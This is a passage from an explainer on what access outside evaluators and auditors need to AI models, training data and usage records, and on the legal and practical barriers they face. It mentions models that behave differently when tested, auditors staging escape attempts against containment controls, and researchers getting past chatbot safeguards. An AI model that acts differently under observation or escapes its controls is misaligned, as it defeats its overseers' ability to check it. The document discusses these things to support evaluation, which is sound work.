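The evaluator should also compare test results with records of ordinary use, which contain people's chats with the model. If the developer has no legal basis for sharing these chats, it can run the comparison itself using the evaluator's method, and the evaluator can check a de-identified sample.

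### Searching for hazardous or illegal training material

To check whether training data contains a virology protocol or an illegal image, an evaluator needs some form of access to the data. The weights are unlikely to reveal such an item, because a model memorises only a small part of what it learns from. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* distinguishes three forms of access: a yes-or-no answer about a particular item, a sample or other part of the data, and the complete set.

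Yes-or-no answers about training data reveal the least. An evaluator could submit 500 hazardous protocols and ask which of them the developer used, but someone with access to the data has to verify the answers. A search for exact wording misses translations and paraphrases. The model's answers can also wrongly suggest that the developer used a text, since research cited in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* found that language models can reproduce a passage even when none of its word sequences were in the training data.

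Establishing that nothing is missing is even harder. A developer could show the evaluator a clean data set and withhold another. Statistical tests can support the claim that the model learned from the disclosed data, but they can't rule out other sources. Training logs would help. If they record 15 trillion tokens and the disclosed data contains 12 trillion, the developer has to account for the other 3 trillion, perhaps by showing that it used some of the data twice.

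The developer merely has a right to refuse to disclose most hazardous text, but some material is illegal for an evaluator even to hold. In many countries, possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime even for an audit, so a demand for a complete copy of the data could create a true conflict of laws. The solution is for evaluators to compare the images' digital fingerprints and leave confirmation to organisations legally authorised to handle such images. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this approach in 2023 on LAION-5B, a public list of about five billion links to images that developers had used for training. Outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of the matches.

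Searching the training data for harmful material can't prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. A model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer, so the evaluator still needs to test its capabilities.

### Measuring discrimination

To find out whether a decision system discriminates, an auditor needs its results for many people, the groups they belong to, and some independent evidence of who deserved a favourable decision. The training data alone isn't enough. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* explains that a developer can give more weight to an under-represented group during training, so a system may be fair or unfair whether or not its data is representative.

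The number of records an auditor needs depends on the size of the difference in refusal rates. Ana's lender refused 20% of reliable applicants from her district and 10% of those from elsewhere. An auditor would need about 200 reliable applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If the rates were 11% and 10%, the auditor would need nearly 15,000 from each.

A company can share applicants' districts if it has a legal basis. An outside auditor will usually see only group totals for ethnicity and health, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

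### The four questions compared

| Question | Access needed | Legal obstacle | True conflict or permission to withhold? | Present resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a dangerous capability? | A version that doesn't refuse, and the ability to retrain it | Trade secrets and contract terms | Permission to withhold | The Commission can order access; others need the developer's consent |
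| Does it behave differently when tested? | Weights and internal states, training data, and records of ordinary use | Trade secrets for the model; data protection for users' chats | Permission for the model; possibly a true conflict for the chats | Supervised access to the model; de-identified samples or tests run by the developer |
| Did its training data contain hazardous or illegal material? | A search of the complete data, with training logs | Trade secrets, suppliers' rights, data protection and criminal law | Permission for the developer's own secrets; possibly a true conflict for the rest | Searches on the developer's computers, using fingerprints for illegal images |
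| Does a decision system discriminate? | Many people's data, results and later outcomes | Data protection, especially for ethnicity and health | Possibly a true conflict if an outsider demands individual records | The company runs the test and gives the auditor totals |

Only the second question clearly calls for white-box access, so refusing to share its weights does not give a developer a good reason to refuse the other three tests.

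### Three fallacies in data transparency laws

A law can require disclosure and still leave all four questions unanswered. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, published by ten Stanford researchers in January 2026, attributes this to three fallacies, which it describes as gaps in specification, enforcement and impact.

Legislators create a specification gap when they require information that can't achieve their aim. California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information, but a woman can't learn from that statement whether a model was trained on her medical blog. She needs a yes-or-no answer about the blog itself, and the researchers found no current policy that requires one.

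The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what officials can check. AB 2013 gives no agency specific responsibility for enforcing it, and California's Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. A developer might rather risk that penalty than disclose honestly and invite a copyright claim. One comparison is with American food labels, often cited as a model for AI transparency. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

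Even accurate information may change nothing, a problem called the impact gap. American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, too many for most of them to understand. Readers also need an alternative to choose. If every good news-writing model learned from copyrighted articles, a customer who objects has no other good model to use. The researchers suggest writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can explain them to everyone else.

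The specification gap is the most useful of these ideas for drafting a request, because it leads to the second step of the method above. The criticism of enforcement fits California better than the EU, where the AI Office can now impose large fines. But the AI Office checks a public summary mainly against a template, so the researchers' doubts about whether anyone can verify the contents still apply there.

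### Outside evaluators without legal powers

An independent researcher can send questions to a public chatbot, but the service's terms may prohibit the questions needed to test its safety. To find out whether a model will explain how to attack a hospital, the researcher has to try to get past its safeguards, and the company can treat that as misuse and close the account. The exemption from section 1201 that American researchers sought in 2024 would not have stopped companies from closing accounts for this reason.

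*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for safety research done in good faith and reported responsibly. *Frontier AI Auditing* also supports legal protection, provided researchers follow established good practice. It warns against creating a liability gap, in which nobody has to pay for harm that a careless auditor causes. Such protection would help many researchers and place little burden on developers, but it would only make existing access safer to use. It would not give anyone the weights or a version of the model without refusals.

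Evaluators who want more access have to negotiate for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that they usually work under individual confidential contracts, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some evaluators also depend on these developers for funding. If a developer commissions six evaluations and can block publication of any of them, readers may see the four favourable ones and not know that the other two exist.

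A contract can protect secrets without giving the developer that control. It should let the developer correct factual errors and remove confidential details within a fixed period, say 30 days, while the evaluator decides the conclusions. The evaluator should also be free to publish:

- the exact version of the model and the dates of the tests;
- the access requested, and any part the developer refused;
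- the time and computing power available;
- the changes to the model that would make the results out of date.

The last item matters because developers often update a model without giving evaluators another chance to test it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests using AI to summarise or analyse documents that the auditors aren't allowed to see. The AI's output needs checking, because an auditor who can't read the documents can't spot an omission in the summary. Planting invented incidents in the files beforehand would test for omissions, as it does in a search of chat logs.

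### The auditors promised by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to bring in outside auditors by the end of 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and company executives signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

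The companies set a deadline of 31 December to form their internal teams and bring in an outside auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so an auditor could start work a month before there are any agreed standards to audit against.

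The published commitments do not specify what the auditors may see. They don't mention weights, training data, or models that run only inside a company. A serious audit will need more than black-box access. For example, one of the controls is meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways. To test it, an auditor would have to inspect the test environment's settings, read the activity logs and stage an escape attempt.

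Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep their promise even if one hired a firm that helped design its controls and the other gave full access to an auditor with no ties to it. Desai also wants reports to state their scope, limits and main findings. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but her criticism of the Accord is sound.

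The board committee will receive the auditors' findings, but the companies have not clearly committed to publishing them. Government reviews may not make findings public either, because they too are voluntary. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported in August that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish its framework for reviewing advanced models. When a company announces its auditor, journalists and customers should ask which models the contract covers, what access it guarantees and who can stop publication of the findings.

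### Does deeper access make theft easier?

Developers object that every additional person with access creates another opportunity for theft. Charnock and colleagues agree that white-box access carries the greatest security risk. A model's gradients and activations (the internal signals it produces as it processes text) can help someone reverse engineer it. In some circumstances, an attacker might recover the weights.

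Black-box access carries this risk too. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of two small OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20. A developer therefore can't treat black-box access as safe and every deeper form as reckless, although one layer is a tiny part of a model and recovering it doesn't mean that an evaluator could easily steal the rest.

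The objection is strongest when evaluators want to take away a copy of the weights, and much weaker when they work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues recommend these two safeguards. Evaluators should also leave the raw activations on the developer's computers. If one layer produces 10,000 numbers for each token, at two bytes each, a million tokens generate 20 gigabytes. The evaluator can analyse these there and take away a few pages of results.

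Some risk remains, because a criminal could steal an evaluator's password or bribe a member of the team. The developer faces the same risk from its own employees and can apply the same controls to evaluators. It should have to explain why those controls are good enough for hundreds of engineers but not for five supervised visitors. This security objection does not apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

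### Trusted third parties or public disclosure

A legislature could try to avoid this negotiation by removing trade secret protection wherever the public interest is strong enough. Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, support the public's right to know about AI but oppose such broad exceptions, which they expect to be uncertain, cover too much and achieve too little. They would rather secure the right through third-party participation and "public-interest stewardship".

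Suppose a law ends secrecy for any AI system "of significant public interest". A company that sells appointment software to hospitals can't predict whether the law covers its product. If it does, the company may have to reveal harmless secrets, such as how it compresses its files. Patients could then download the weights and still not know whether the software gives some of them later appointments. A steward with the skill to test the software and a duty to act for patients could tell them much more without disclosing nearly as much of the company's information.

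The case for public disclosure is that nobody has to choose the right steward. Because the LAION-5B list was public, Thiel could search it without persuading its creators that they might have a problem. An appointed steward may look only for the dangers in its instructions, run out of money or grow too close to the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients.

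Keller and Aplin are most persuasive about weights and hazardous data, because publishing them could help attackers and most readers couldn't interpret them. Their argument is weaker for test scores, safety thresholds and the names of public data sets, which developers can usually publish with few drawbacks. Publishing the steward's methods and level of access would also let outsiders judge the steward.

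### Shortages of staff, money and method

An assessment can fail for reasons that aren't legal. Assessors can separate the causes by asking whether the problem would remain if the developer agreed to every request.

Much of the access would be enough for capability tests, but evaluators would still need computing power, and specialists to judge whether an attack plan or a laboratory protocol would work. Many of these specialists already work for AI companies. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes government agencies as having few or no AI experts, and expresses doubt that existing privacy and consumer agencies could investigate misleading data disclosures. Partly for this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for private auditors under public supervision, with a separate body to audit the auditors. It also calls for alternatives to the usual arrangement in which the company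 under audit pays.

Evaluators checking whether a model recognizes tests are limited mainly by their methods. An evaluator with every weight and log can find and suppress one pattern that signals a test, but has no reliable way to establish that the model doesn't use another. Training data searches have a similar weakness, because evaluators can look only for material that somebody has thought of.

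Discrimination tests may need facts that nobody has recorded. A lender knows which of its borrowers repaid, but it can't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a court order can't produce that information. The lender could obtain some of it by approving a small random group of applicants whom it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay. It would have to accept some losses, and the results would take months or years.
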